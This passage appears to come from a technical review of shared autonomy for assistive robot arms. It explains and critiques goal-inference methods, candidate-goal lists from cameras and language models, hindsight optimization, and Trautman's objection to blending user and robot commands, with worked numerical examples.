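This filter has the structure of a hidden Markov model, in which a hidden variable switches among a few states and each state produces observations with certain probabilities. Jain and Argall compute those probabilities from the geometry of the scene. A designer can also learn them from recordings, as surgical systems have done to recognize the steps of a task. Learned probabilities are useful when a task has stages that recur in a typical order. They are less useful when the cups move between sessions, because a push that used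 to mean cup A may now mean cup B. A cost-based model would only have to compute the new distances.

The filter can combine several kinds of evidence, including gaze, by multiplying their likelihoods. The fuller of the two versions that Jain and Argall tested uses the user's commands and the distance from the hand to each goal. Using distance brings back part of the feedback problem. When assistance moves the hand toward a cup, the shorter distance raises the cup's probability, and it is counted again at every time step while the hand stays there. The possibility of switching goals limits how high that probability can go, but a builder can avoid the loop by leaving distance out while assistance is active, or by counting only the part of the motion that the user's command would have produced.

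Pauses are a separate difficulty. A user of modal control stops steering whenever they switch modes, and someone who tires easily may stop often. Gopinath and Argall designed a predictor for such users, based on dynamic field theory, which researchers first developed to describe the activity of groups of neurons. In the simplest case, with n goals and no changes of goal, the belief follows

rate of change of b(g) = (1/n − b(g)) / τ + effect of the user's input

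The first term returns the belief toward being equal across goals, at a rate set by the time constant τ. The second term raises the belief in a goal if the user moves toward it, if their rotation agrees with what the system would do for that goal, or if the hand is close to it. With τ equal to ten time steps, a belief of 0.77 in one of two cups falls to about 0.60 after ten steps without input.

Gopinath and Argall argue that the belief should become even during a long pause because the old evidence is out of date. A recursive Bayesian filter instead drifts toward the balance its switching probabilities imply, which may favor some goals for no good reason. That objection doesn't apply to Jain and Argall's switching rule, which makes all switches equally likely and so gives an even balance. Their rule also discards evidence quickly. With two goals, Δ = 0.1 and no new evidence, a belief of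 0.77 drops to 0.53 in ten steps. At 50 updates a second, that takes a fifth of a second, far less than a mode switch takes. Both Δ and τ have to match the update rate and the length of the user's normal pauses. If the user rarely changes goals, it is better to keep the belief unchanged through a pause, as the fixed-goal model does, than to discard evidence every time they press the mode button.

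### What the comparisons measured

Jain and Argall compared four predictors: the distance formula that many blending systems use to compute confidence, the shortcut based on the start and current positions, their own filter using distance alone, and the same filter using both distance and user commands. The participants were twelve able-bodied novices, who used a three-axis joystick to operate Kinova's MICO assistive arm.

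In the first experiment, participants watched the arm replay 30 motions that an expert had recorded, in scenes with two to four possible goals. They named the goal they thought the arm was heading for, or said they were not sure. In eight of the motions, the expert had changed goals on the way. Participants found the task hard and were often unsure, but they were right more often than wrong. The full filter was correct more of the time than they were. The distance formula made no confident prediction until very near the end, so it had both the fewest correct predictions and the fewest wrong ones.

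The participants then steered the arm themselves through four tasks while all four predictors ran in the background without assisting. A prediction counted as correct if it gave the right goal a probability at least 30 percentage points higher than any other goal's. The distance formula was correct significantly less often than the others and would have started assistance significantly later. The shortcut identified the goal earliest. It was correct somewhat more often than the full filter when the user kept the same goal, and the full filter did better when the goal changed, but neither difference was statistically significant.

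The clearest result was in log-loss, the average of −log b(g) for the true goal over the trial. Log-loss penalizes confident mistakes. With two goals, an even belief scores 0.69, while a belief of 0.99 in the wrong goal scores 4.6. When users changed goals, the shortcut often assigned high probability to the wrong goal, and the full filter had a significantly lower log-loss. Log-loss is the more relevant measure for a planner that uses the whole belief, because the planner can act sensibly on an uncertain belief but not on a confidently wrong one.

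In the last stage, the participants repeated the tasks with assistance, first with the distance-only filter and then with the full one. They finished fastest with the full filter and slowest without assistance. From the description, everyone seems to have done the three rounds in the same order, so practice may explain part of the gain. The study never tested the shortcut with assistance, and it compared the predictors on unassisted driving, where the self-confirming loop can't occur.

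Gopinath and Argall compared the methods in 500 simulated trials with three to five goals and a simulated user who steered noisily along a straight line. The program dropped some commands at random and could change the goal every five to eight time steps, in trials that averaged 615 steps. The dynamic-field predictor and the recursive Bayesian filter were effectively tied, naming the correct goal 87.46% and 87.43% of the time. The shortcut was right only 59.15% of the time because it assumes a fixed goal, and constantly changing goals are a much harsher test than reaching for a cup. The accuracy figures left out periods with no user input, which the dynamic-field method was designed to handle, so its main advantage is still supported only by theory.

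Researchers have not settled which predictor is best for newer systems. In *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a recursive Bayesian filter without a cost function. They train a separate policy for each object from demonstrations, and the filter raises an object's probability when the user's commands resemble what that object's policy would do. One part of the similarity score compares the latest direction and reacts quickly, while the other compares the last six commands and is less sensitive to noise. This approach suits builders who have demonstrations but no convincing cost function.

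Twelve people used the system to grasp stationery, sometimes changing goals once or going back and forth between two objects. Ordinary shared autonomy with this filter shortened the task compared with unassisted control, but it did not noticeably reduce the disagreement between the user's commands and the robot's. When users went back and forth, disagreement was higher than without assistance. A version that also made the arm easier or harder to move, depending on whether the user agreed with the prediction, was faster and produced less disagreement than ordinary shared autonomy. Chen and colleagues did not test other predictors, so their results can't separate the disagreement caused by the filter from that caused by the blending.

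All of these methods assume that the command the robot receives is the one the user meant to give. That assumption is doubtful for a sip-and-puff device, which the user operates by breathing into a straw, because the device can easily register a soft puff as a hard one. *Interface-level Intent Inference for Environment-agnostic Robot Teleoperation Assistance* presents a method that estimates the intended command using a neural network trained on how people operate the device. The method needs no list of goals or model of where the user is going, so a builder could run it before any of the goal predictors.

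## Where the list of candidate goals comes from

The system needs a list of candidate goals before its first Bayes update. The two-cup example assumed this list. In a real kitchen, the user might want any of a dozen objects, and might want to lift one, pour from it or put it away. A designer can write the list by hand, fill it with the objects a camera detects, or have a language model propose goals during the task. The last two methods can include goals the designer didn't foresee, but they depend on more components that can fail.

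### Lists written in advance

A hand-written list suits a place that rarely changes, such as a workbench with fixed tools. The designer can measure every grasp pose and check its cost-to-go. The list goes out of date as soon as someone moves or adds an object.

The user can also supply the goal directly. In *From Perception to Assistance* (2026), the user names an object in words, and a detector that accepts free-form descriptions finds it in the camera image. The list then has one entry, so the system doesn't have to infer the goal, but the user needs a second way of giving commands. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues point out in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) that many disabled users can't use natural language as an interface.

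### Objects that a camera detects

Belsare and colleagues built VOSA (vision-only shared autonomy), which makes its list with one depth camera mounted at the end of the arm. It needs no demonstrations from the user. The list takes four steps:

1. The camera records color and depth, and the system turns them into a cloud of points in space.
2. The system removes the points that belong to the table and the background.
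3. YOLOv5, an off-the-shelf object detector, counts the objects. VOSA ignores the detector's labels and uses only the number.
4. A clustering algorithm, k-means, divides the points into that many groups. The center of each group becomes a candidate goal.

VOSA needs an accurate object count. If the detector counts three objects as two, one group will probably cover two of them, and its center may lie in the empty space between them. The system updates the list of candidate goals only when the camera is far enough away, because its type of depth camera loses accuracy at close range. After each placement, the arm returns to a home position so the camera can view the scene again. The places where the user might put an object down still come from a hand-written list.

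VOSA then gives each candidate a confidence:

c(g) = 0.3 (u · a_g) + 0.7 exp(−d)

Here a_g is a step of length one toward the goal and d is the distance to the goal. The system picks the goal with the highest confidence and blends in assistance toward it with a weight of at most 0.8.

These confidences are not probabilities and don't have to add up to one. In the made-up two-cup example, with each unit equal to 10 centimeters and d in meters, a push straight ahead gives both cups a confidence of 0.66, although it gives no evidence of which one the user wants. Being close to several objects can therefore make the system confident before the user's inputs indicate which one they want.

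Eighteen people used a game controller to do each task on a Kinova Gen3 arm with VOSA, without assistance, and with a baseline that used the same prediction and blending but got its object list from the experimenters. In the first task, they moved two objects onto pedestals, and the baseline's list was perfect. VOSA was significantly faster than unassisted control and took about 8 seconds (10.5%) longer than the baseline. Belsare and colleagues call VOSA non-inferior to the baseline, but they seem to have taken the margin from the results instead of fixing it beforehand, so the study gives only an estimate of how much time detection adds compared with a perfect list.

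In the second task, participants put drinks on a shelf while another person kept unloading more, so the baseline's list was correct only at the start. VOSA took 1.7% less time and 7.7% less joystick input than the baseline, but neither difference was significant. In the third task, the experimenters left the target off the baseline's list, and VOSA was significantly faster and took less input. Most participants preferred VOSA in the second and third tasks, but three of the 18 preferred unassisted control in every task.

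A list of objects may still contain things the gripper can't pick up. *GUIDER* (Kenny, Contreras and colleagues, 2026) adds geometric checks that keep only regions the gripper can grasp. The system discards everything more than a meter from the camera and everything within 1 to 3 centimeters of the table surface, depending on the scene. The second filter removes false objects such as paper labels, but it could presumably remove a flat knife too.

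Kenny and colleagues replayed recordings of one person performing 20 manipulation steps, including making tea and fetching medicine. The system inferred a correct grasp candidate every time and was confident in its prediction after 3.7 seconds on average, long before the first grasp. Building the list of candidates took almost 5 seconds, and the list then stayed fixed for that step. The system did not assist anyone, so the study tests only the list and the inference.

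### Goals that a language model proposes

The system can't infer what the user wants to do with an object from its position alone. *CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who moves a jar of pasta toward a laptop and a cooking pot. The jar may be closer to the laptop, but the user almost certainly wants the pot.

Their system, Casper, uses vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text, to propose goals and choose among them. Each goal combines a skill with an object, such as "pour into the pot". While the user drives the robot, Casper works in the background:

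1. Object detectors find the objects in the scene.
2. A VLM lists the feasible goals. Its instructions tell it to leave out manipulation of anything more than 0.7 meters away and anything the robot has already done.
3. A second VLM looks at recent images and picks one goal from the list. Marks on the images show the objects, the gripper and the direction in which it has been moving.
4. Casper makes several such calls in parallel. If enough of them agree, it suggests the goal aloud.
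5. The user accepts or rejects the suggestion with a key. If they accept, the robot carries out one of eight programmed skills by itself and then returns control.

The vote in step 4 is a confidence estimate. In recorded tests, removing it raised the share of wrong predictions. Accuracy also rose as the driving history got longer, up to about 100 time steps, and Liu and colleagues then used that length in their user study.

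In that study, 13 able-bodied people operated a two-armed mobile robot. They fetched pasta from a shelf and poured it into a container, carried a toy through a door to a container on another table, and opened several kinds of door. One baseline chose the nearest object. Another was a recursive Bayesian filter that, like the simpler version Jain and Argall tested, used only distance. Both baselines could predict only the user's intended object, so Casper supplied the skill to use.

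| Method | Tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 76.4% | 256.0 s |
| Nearest object | 40.3% | 248.0 s |
| Recursive Bayesian filter | 45.0% | 253.1 s |
| Casper | 88.9% | 218.5 s |

Both baselines did worse than no assistance, even though Casper supplied the skill and they only had to choose the object. They made mistakes such as trying to pick up the table. This is good evidence that distance is a poor guide to the user's goal when objects have different uses, but weaker evidence against Bayesian inference in general. A Bayesian filter could start with a prior that makes pouring pasta onto a laptop very unlikely, and neither baseline had such a prior.

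### Goals as particles

Casper makes a new list of candidate goals for each subtask. A particle filter can also revise the list while it updates the probabilities from new evidence. It represents a belief with a fixed number of guesses, called particles, and several particles can represent the same guess. The probability of a guess is its share of the particles' total weight.

In a made-up kitchen example, a filter keeps ten particles of equal weight. Four represent the goal of picking up a sponge, three opening the oven, and three picking up a cup. The user then pushes the joystick toward the oven.

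| Goal | Particles before | Probability of the push under this goal | Share of weight after the push | Particles after resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 4 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 1 |
| Open the oven | 3 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 7 |
| Pick up the cup | 3 | 0.2 | 0.21 | 2 |

The weighting step is an ordinary Bayes update that multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of the push given its goal. The oven gets 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 out of a total of 2.8, or 0.64.

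The resampling step draws ten new particles at random from the old ones, with repetition allowed and with probability proportional to their weights. The last column shows a typical result. All ten particles have equal weight again, and most of them represent the likely goal. Resampling keeps the filter from using computation on guesses that the evidence has nearly ruled out. It can also lose a goal by chance, and in this example about one resampling in five leaves out the sponge.

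A proposal step then adds new guesses, such as putting food in the oven once it is open.

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) shows how to weight a newly proposed goal. Its filter models how people guess the word that someone is spelling with lettered blocks. The weight of a new word is its prior probability, times the probability of all the moves so far if that word were the goal, divided by the probability that the proposal method would suggest it. If the method suggests "sponge" twice as often as "cup", the division halves the weight of each "sponge" proposal relative to each "cup" proposal. Without this correction, a word would seem more likely to be the goal just because the method suggests it often.

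Fu and colleagues use a large language model (LLM) to propose goals for a robot arm. It receives a text description of the scene and the goals that the user has completed or rejected. Parallel calls return proposals, and the system groups those that mean the same thing. It keeps processing proposals until the estimated coverage reaches 0.95:

coverage = 1 − f₁ / n

where n is the number of proposals and f₁ is the number of goals that have come up exactly once. Suppose 20 proposals contain "pick up the sponge" nine times, "open the oven" six times, "pick up the cup" four times and "push the microwave" once. Coverage is 1 − 1/20 = 0.95, so the system stops. It drops the microwave and starts with weights of 9/19, 6/19 and 4/19.

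This rule, the Good-Turing estimator, gives the coverage, which is the chance that the LLM's next proposal would repeat an earlier one. Coverage can be 1 even if the LLM never proposes the user's goal, so it does not measure the chance that the goal is on the list.

After each joystick input, the system compares the input with the motion it would make for each goal and raises the weight of the goals that match. No weight may exceed 0.95, so the system can still switch to another goal. As described, the method departs from a textbook particle filter in two ways. A new batch of LLM proposals replaces random resampling, and the number of times the LLM proposes a goal sets its starting weight, without the correction that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make. The LLM's proposal frequencies therefore become the prior, which is reasonable only if it proposes goals about as often as users want them.

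Twelve people tested the particle filter with a joystick in three tabletop scenes. They compared it with unassisted control, Casper, and SAPS, which blends joystick input with a pretrained robot policy. Participants told SAPS their goal aloud. In two scenes for which the systems had prepared skills or training, the particle filter succeeded more often and took less total time than Casper and SAPS. It was about as fast and successful as unassisted control, but people spent less time steering. Eleven of the 12 preferred it, and participants said Casper "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal".

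In the third scene, which had no prepared skills, SAPS succeeded about 67% of the time, while the particle filter reached 100% by the third attempt, after learning from the user's own driving. Participants repeated that scene only with the particle filter, so some of the gain may come from practice. Casper also ran on a different language model from the one Liu and colleagues used. Fu and colleagues did not test their system with a fixed list, so it is unclear how much the changing list contributed. SAPS did worse even though it had the correct goal, which suggests that the quality of the assistance also mattered a great deal.

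### How long the list should be

A short list may leave out the real goal, in which case the system can only help with the wrong ones. Adding goals makes this less likely, but it takes more computation and divides the system's belief among more candidates.

Suppose all goals start out equally likely, and every input is three times as likely under the user's real goal as under any other. After one input, the probability of the real goal is 0.75 on a list of two goals, 0.25 on a list of ten and 0.06 on a list of 50. The system needs two inputs to raise that probability above 0.8 on the list of two, four on the list of ten and five on the list of 50. Adding goals that are easy to tell apart therefore delays a confident prediction only slightly.

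Goals that produce the same inputs are a bigger problem. If a list contains both "pick up the cup" and "move the cup to the sink", the user's approach to the cup fits both equally well, and neither goal's probability can exceed 0.5 until the motions differ. A system that requires a probability of 0.8 before helping won't help during the approach, just as with the three bites on the plate. Different wordings of one goal cause the same problem, which is why Fu and colleagues merge them.

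Their system also withholds assistance when the user's input points away from the motion toward every goal, since that suggests the real goal is missing from the list. A longer list weakens this check. With just three goals evenly spaced around the gripper on a flat table, any push points within 60 degrees of one of them, so the check never triggers.

In the word-guessing experiments of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, between 145 and 807 English words were possible, depending on the blocks. Considering all of them took 7.3 seconds per move on a laptop, while a particle filter took 0.08 seconds with two particles and 0.95 with 50. The particle filter gave the right word an average probability of 0.17 to 0.18, slightly higher than the 0.15 from the full list. However, its results varied much more from run to run with two particles (a standard deviation of 0.22) than with 50 (0.05).

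The average also hides failures on unusual goals. When the word was "chump", the two-particle filter mostly missed it until the last move because its proposals favored common words such as "jump". The full list gave "chump" a substantial probability earlier. A robot whose proposals come from a language model could be similarly slow to recognize the goals of a user with unusual habits. One remedy would be to always keep that user's past goals on the list.

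### Whole belief or one goal

VOSA, Casper and the particle-filter system all commit to one goal when they act. VOSA assists toward the object with the highest confidence. Casper carries out the goal the user confirms. Fu and colleagues' particle-filter system maintains a belief over the whole list but assists only with the top goal, once that goal's weight exceeds 0.8. Even then, the assistance gets a weight of just 0.1 in the blend. *I See What You Want* (2026) likewise predicts a single task description from the driving history and passes it to a robot policy, which continues the task alone.

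*Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) infers the goal from the user's gaze and the arm's motion. It makes more use of the belief, setting the level of autonomy from the belief's entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread across the goals. But entropy alone doesn't indicate whether the likely goals call for the same motion. In the two-cup example, entropy is highest at the start, when moving straight ahead would help with either cup.

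A planner that uses the whole belief could work with a changing list, but it would need a cost-to-go for every entry. For VOSA's objects, the distance from the gripper would be enough. A goal such as "open the oven" is harder, because the code an LLM writes for it produces motions without estimating how much of the task is left. The designer would have to add that estimate, for example from the number of steps left in the skill and the distance to the next one.

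## Choosing an action that helps under several goals

Given a list of goals, a belief over them and a cost-to-go for each, the system must choose one motion for the robot. The best choice minimizes Q*(b, u, a), which is hard to compute because it depends on every input the user might give later. Javdani and colleagues approximate it with hindsight optimization, which averages the costs for the individual goals, weighted by the belief. The system can compute these costs one goal at a time.

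### Swapping the minimum and the expectation

Let V^π(x, g) be the expected cost of following policy π from position x if the user's goal is g. The value of a belief is then

V*(b) = min_π Σ_g b(g) V^π(x, g)

The minimum is outside the sum, so a single policy has to serve every goal. It can react to the user's inputs, but it can't act on a goal that the inputs haven't revealed. Hindsight optimization moves the minimum inside:

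V_HS(b) = Σ_g b(g) min_π V^π(x, g) = Σ_g b(g) V_g(x)

Each goal now gets its own best policy, as if the system were about to learn which goal is the right one. What remains is the average of the ordinary costs-to-go. For a single action, the same step gives

Q_HS(b, u, a) = Σ_g b(g) Q_g(x, u, a), where Q_g(x, u, a) = C_g(x, u, a) + V_g(x′)

The system takes the same action a whatever the goal is, and the formula assumes that the goal becomes known at the next step.

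This assumption is the best case, so V_HS can't be higher than the true value. To see why, take any policy π. If the goal is g, its cost is at least V_g(x), because V_g(x) is the cost of the best policy for that goal. Averaging over the goals keeps the inequality:

Σ_g b(g) V^π(x, g) ≥ Σ_g b(g) V_g(x)

This holds for every policy, including the best one, so V_HS(b) ≤ V*(b). In the made-up two-cup example, V_HS is 5 at the start, while the true value lies between 5 and 8.

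A bound that is too low can still lead to the right action, because the choice depends only on how the actions rank. If the formula underestimates every action by the same amount, their order doesn't change. The order can be wrong when some actions would make the user's next input more informative, since the formula doesn't count the benefit of that information.

Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling's *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (1995) introduced the approximation for POMDPs under the name QMDP. The other name, hindsight optimization, comes from Chong, Givan and Chang's *A Framework for Simulation-Based Network Control via Hindsight Optimization* (2000), where the unknown was future network traffic. A controller sampled possible futures, found the best decisions for each as if that future were known, and averaged the results. *Probabilistic Planning via Determinization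 in Hindsight* (2008), by Yoon, Fern and colleagues, applied the idea to planning with random outcomes. In shared autonomy the unknown is the user's goal, and there are few enough goals to average over all of them without sampling.

### The opposite assumption

Javdani and colleagues point out that Hauser's 2013 planner assumes no further information will arrive, so it searches for a single trajectory that is good on average.

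The true value, V*(b), lies between the estimate that assumes the system will learn nothing more about the goal and the estimate that assumes it will learn everything. A fixed trajectory is one of the policies the system could follow, so the expected cost of the best fixed trajectory can't be lower than V*(b). In the two-cup example, that trajectory goes to one cup and then the other, for an average cost of 8.

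The planner's squared-distance cost makes the average easy to compute. If ḡ is the average position of the goals, weighted by the belief, then

Σ_g b(g) |x − g|² = |x − ḡ|² + a constant

The planner can therefore treat the whole belief as a single goal at ḡ. But there may be nothing at ḡ. When the belief in cup A is 0.77, ḡ is at (4, 1.62), an empty spot on the table about 1.4 units from cup A. If the cost-to-go is plain distance instead, the expected cost is lowest at cup A.

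### One step in the two-cup example

The table gives Q for four one-unit first steps from (0, 0), and the averages under two beliefs. Cup A lies about 37 degrees to the left of straight ahead.

| Step | Q for cup A | Q for cup B | Average if b(A) = 0.5 | Average if b(A) = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 5.24 | 5.24 | 5.24 | 5.24 |
| 22 degrees to the left | 5.04 | 5.56 | 5.30 | 5.16 |
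| Straight toward cup A | 5.00 | 5.82 | 5.41 | 5.19 |
| Straight toward cup B | 5.82 | 5.00 | 5.41 | 5.63 |

When both cups are equally likely, the best step is straight ahead. It shortens the distance to each cup from 5 to 4.24, though it isn't the best step for either cup alone. After one push to the left raises the belief in cup A to 0.77, the best of the four steps is a compromise that leans toward cup A without heading straight for it.

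A robot arm can move in infinitely many directions at many speeds, so the system can't list all its options. Javdani and colleagues usually can't compute the exact minimum of the expected cost, Q, so their system uses the gradient, or slope, of Q to move in the direction in which the cost falls fastest.

With distance as the cost-to-go, each cup pulls on the gripper with a strength of 1, along the straight line to the cup. The system weights each pull by the probability it assigns to that cup, then adds the pulls up. At (0, 0), the pull toward cup A is (0.8, 0.6) and the pull toward cup B is (0.8, −0.6). If the two cups are equally likely, the sideways parts cancel, leaving a pull of 0.8 straight ahead.

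Predict-then-blend gives no help here if its distance threshold D is 4, because the nearest cup is 5 units away and the confidence is therefore zero. A user who steers straight ahead has to move about 1.35 units before assistance starts. Raising D to 10 would make assistance start immediately, with a confidence of 0.5, but it would be directed toward a single cup when there is no reason to favor that cup over the others.

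As the gripper moves forward, less of the remaining motion is common to both cups, so the pull weakens from 0.71 at (1, 0) to 0.55 at (2, 0) and 0.32 at (3, 0). At (4, 0) the cups are directly to the left and right, their pulls cancel, and the assistance stops. The user then has to show which cup they want. Blending with D = 4, by contrast, still assists at (4, 0). The nearest cup is 3 units away, so the confidence is 0.25 and the robot pulls toward whichever cup the predictor selects.

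Javdani and colleagues draw the same contrast for two goals, defining confidence as the higher probability minus the lower one. In the two-cup example, the strength of the assistance is:

| Belief in cup A | Confidence | Assistance at (0, 0) | Assistance at (4, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the robot is between the cups, its assistance grows in proportion to its confidence about which cup the user wants, much as in a blending system. When it is farther back, it can provide most of its assistance without any such confidence. The designer doesn't have to write an arbitration function for either case.

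### Half speed or full speed

Suppose a slope of 1 makes the gripper move one unit per step, the gripper is at (4, 0), and the system assigns a probability of 0.77 to cup A. The gradient rule moves the gripper toward cup A at 0.54 units per step, about half speed. A system that minimized the expected cost exactly, with a speed limit of one unit per step, would move it at full speed, because every bit of motion toward cup A lowers the expected cost.

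The exact minimizer would also go at full speed if the belief were 0.51, because a full step would still lower the expected cost, though only by 0.02. At 0.49 it would go at full speed toward cup B. If a user's tremor kept the belief hovering around 0.5, the gripper would lurch from side to side. Under the gradient rule, it would move only 0.02 units per step.

The rules also respond differently when the system has favored the wrong goal. Suppose the user wants cup B and pushes right from (4, 0). With the one-step user model, this push lowers the belief in cup A from 0.77 to 0.31. The system observes the push before it acts, so both rules assist toward cup B. The gradient rule switches from moving 0.54 units left to moving about 0.38 units right. The exact minimizer reverses from full speed left to full speed right in a single step, which could feel to the user as if the robot had taken control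 away.

The gradient rule therefore makes a smaller correction than the cost function alone would imply. This depends on how the designer turns the slope into a speed, since minimizing a straight slope under a speed limit would also give full speed. In the 2015 version, the penalty for departing from the user's command makes the correction half the slope, or 0.27 units in this case. In the 2017 version, the system takes a step proportional to the slope. The drawback is slower help when the system is fairly sure of the goal and right, so a user who does want cup A gets only about half of the assistance the robot could give.

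The size of the pull is also limited, because an average of pulls of strength 1 can't be stronger than 1, however many goals are on the list. If the designer sets the scale so that full assistance produces slower motion than a full push on the joystick, the user can always overpower the assistance in the dimensions that the current mode controls.

### What the user will do next

To compute Q for a goal, the system needs a forecast of the user's inputs for the rest of the task, because those inputs will move the robot too. Javdani and colleagues describe three ways to make one:

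1. Sample the inputs from the user policy. This is the standard form of QMDP. For every sampled input, the system has to work out its own response, and it has to repeat this until the end of the task, many times over.
2. Use only the most likely input at each step. This takes one simulated run per goal, but Javdani notes in his thesis that the result relies heavily on the accuracy of the user policy.
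3. Assume that the user stops giving inputs and the robot finishes the task alone. Javdani and his co-authors call this "robot takes over".

The system estimates the cost-to-go by assuming that the robot will finish the task alone. If the robot would move straight to the target at a fixed speed, the system can calculate this cost with a formula instead of a simulation. The estimate also doesn't use the user policy, so an error in that policy can distort the belief about the user's goal but not the cost-to-go.

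This saves a lot of computation. Suppose a reach takes ten seconds, with 50 updates a second, so that one simulated run has 500 steps. Simulating 100 runs for each of three goals would then require 150,000 steps per update, and each update has to finish within 20 milliseconds.

Javdani and colleagues justify hindsight optimization as an approximation by saying that the user gives inputs all the time, so the system learns about the goal without any special effort. Taken literally, their forecast contradicts this, because it assumes that the user stops giving inputs. The first assumption concerns what the system will learn and the second concerns who will move the robot, but neither describes a real user exactly.

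The thesis adds a fourth option, in which the user finishes the task without assistance. The system would then measure the work that each action leaves for the user, whereas "Robot takes over" counts only the robot's remaining cost. A cost function that included mode switches would favor tilting the fork early, because tilting is tedious for the user and easy for the robot. The fourth option needs the full user policy, which a system can compute in advance for a small discrete world but not easily for an arm that moves continuously.

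### Averaging over goals, choosing among targets

The system averages over goals because the user has only one and it is uncertain which. Within a goal, it takes the minimum over targets because the user accepts any of them. Suppose the positions of cups A and B were two grasp poses on one large object. From (4, 0), averaging over the two poses would leave the gripper in the middle. With the minimum, the system can pick either pose and move there with a pull of 1.

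Taking the minimum relies on the theorem that a goal's cost-to-go equals that of its cheapest target. To prove it, Javdani and colleagues define the cost of a step toward a goal as the cost for whichever target has the lowest cost-to-go after the step:

C_g(x, u, a) = C_κ*(x, u, a), where κ* = argmin_κ V_κ(x′)

When the robot's motion and the user's policy are deterministic, Q for the goal is then Q for that target:

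Q_g(x, u, a) = Q_κ*(x, u, a)

"Robot takes over" meets the condition on the user, whose forecast input is always zero.

The proof works backward from the last time step, where the claim holds because only one step's cost is left. Suppose it holds from some time onward. One step earlier, Q for the goal is the cost of the step for κ* plus the cost-to-go of κ*. This sum is Q for κ*. The best action for the goal therefore can't cost less than the best combination of an action and a target, so V_g is at least as high as the lowest V_κ. Javdani and colleagues also argue that the robot could always commit to one target and follow the best plan for it, so V_g can't be higher than any V_κ. V_g therefore equals the lowest V_κ.

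The second half of the theorem needs one more condition, which the paper's cost function satisfies. The target with the lowest remaining cost after a step must not have a higher cost for the step itself than another target. Suppose the only available step has a cost of 3 and a remaining cost of 1 for a grasp on the rim, but a cost of 1 and a remaining cost of 2 for a grasp on the side. The definition selects the rim because its remaining cost is lower, which gives a total of 4, even though the total for the side is 3. This can't happen when both costs depend only on the distance to the target, by the same rule for every target, because the nearest target then has the lowest value of each. If a designer gives some grasps higher costs than others, selecting the target with the lowest total cost makes the theorem hold again.

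### The loop at 50 updates a second

The whole method comes down to a short loop, which the system repeats every 20 milliseconds:

1. Read the joystick and convert its position into a motion u.
2. Update the belief, using the probability of u under each goal.
3. Calculate the cost-to-go of every target from its distance, and keep the lowest for each goal.
4. Find the slope of each goal's cost-to-go, weight the slopes by the belief and add them up.
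5. Set the assistance action a in the direction in which the expected cost falls, and move the robot by u + a.

With three objects and 16 grasp poses on each, step 3 takes 48 distance calculations.

Javdani and colleagues illustrate the method with a trial in which the robot's hand starts above a table with three objects. While the user does nothing, the robot moves to the position with the lowest expected cost, and the probability that each object is the user's goal stays the same. When the user pushes forward and then left, the probabilities shift toward the objects in those directions. Once one object is clearly the most likely goal, the robot also rotates the hand to grasp it.

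### Can two safe commands add up to a collision?

Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, made a different objection to blending. Even when the system knows the goal, the average of two safe motions may be unsafe. Suppose a glass stands at (2, 0). The user steers around it on the left, through (2, 1), while the planner's best route goes around it on the right, through (2, −1). With equal weights, the blended path goes through the glass.

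Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. If the robot's weight is 0.9, the path passes on the right and overrides the user's safe choice. If it is 0.1, the user steers almost alone. Replanning at every step helps only if the user or the planner changes sides before the robot reaches the glass.

Trautman's alternative keeps several possible routes for both the user and the robot. It selects the most probable combination of a user path, a robot path and the movements of obstacles. A combination scores higher if the user's path fits the inputs, the robot's path is safe and efficient, and the two paths are close together. Suppose the planner gives the right-hand route a weight of 0.6 and the left-hand one 0.4, but the user is already on the left. If the penalty for disagreement multiplies the right-hand route's weight by 0.02 and leaves the other unchanged, the right-hand route's weight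 falls to 0.012 and the robot goes left.

Trautman proves that blending is a special case of this method, and that it gives the best answer, meaning the most probable one under his model, when the user and the planner each have a single likely route. He also claims that blending is suboptimal whenever either has more than one, but his proof supports a slightly weaker statement, that the blend is not always the best combination. He grants that blending does well if the user is close to the planner's top-ranked route. He ran no experiments, so the theorem doesn't show how often blending fails in practice. The collision depends only on geometry, and any builder can check for it.

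A common safeguard is to ignore unsafe inputs from the user. It wouldn't help with the glass, because both inputs are safe until the system combines them. In another thought experiment, from *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (Trautman, 2016), the safeguard does harm. A person steering a robot through a crowded hallway hears that an elevator is coming and knows the crowd will soon move toward it, so they direct the robot straight ahead. The safeguard rejects the command because people are still in the way. The robot edges toward the wall, where the crowd traps it. A rule against unsafe inputs can therefore discard something the user knows and the robot doesn't.

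Blending has nevertheless remained common. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), a paper on shared control for navigation, describes blending as a frequent starting point and notes that other researchers have applied Trautman's probabilistic approach to wheelchairs.

### What choosing the action after the input repairs

Javdani and colleagues cite Trautman's objection as one of two main drawbacks of blending. They point out that their own system optimizes its action *a* given the user's input *u*, instead of computing the two separately. But the robot still carries out *u* + *a*, so the objection may apply to their method as well.

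In the full formulation, Q_g(x, u, a) includes the cost-to-go at x′, the position the robot reaches after the user's motion u and the system's motion a are combined. If the cost function penalizes hitting the glass, any a that would combine with u to hit it has a high Q under every goal, so the system chooses a different a. A blending system never evaluates the combined motion that the robot will make.

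The fast version loses most of this protection. Its cost function leaves out obstacles. It also uses the slope at the robot's current position, so the correction depends on u only through the belief. The result is again a sum of two motions, and the method doesn't check where that sum takes the robot.

Averaging over goals can cause a collision even when the user gives no input. With the glass at (2, 0), the direct routes to cups A and B each miss its center by 1.2 units. If the belief is split evenly between the cups, the average of the two pulls points straight ahead, so the gripper drives into the glass. If the costs-to-go took the glass into account, the gripper would stop just in front of it. From there the shortest way to cup A goes left and the shortest way to cup B goes right, so the pulls cancel, as they do between the cups. A planner that compared whole short paths could pick a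 side instead of stopping.

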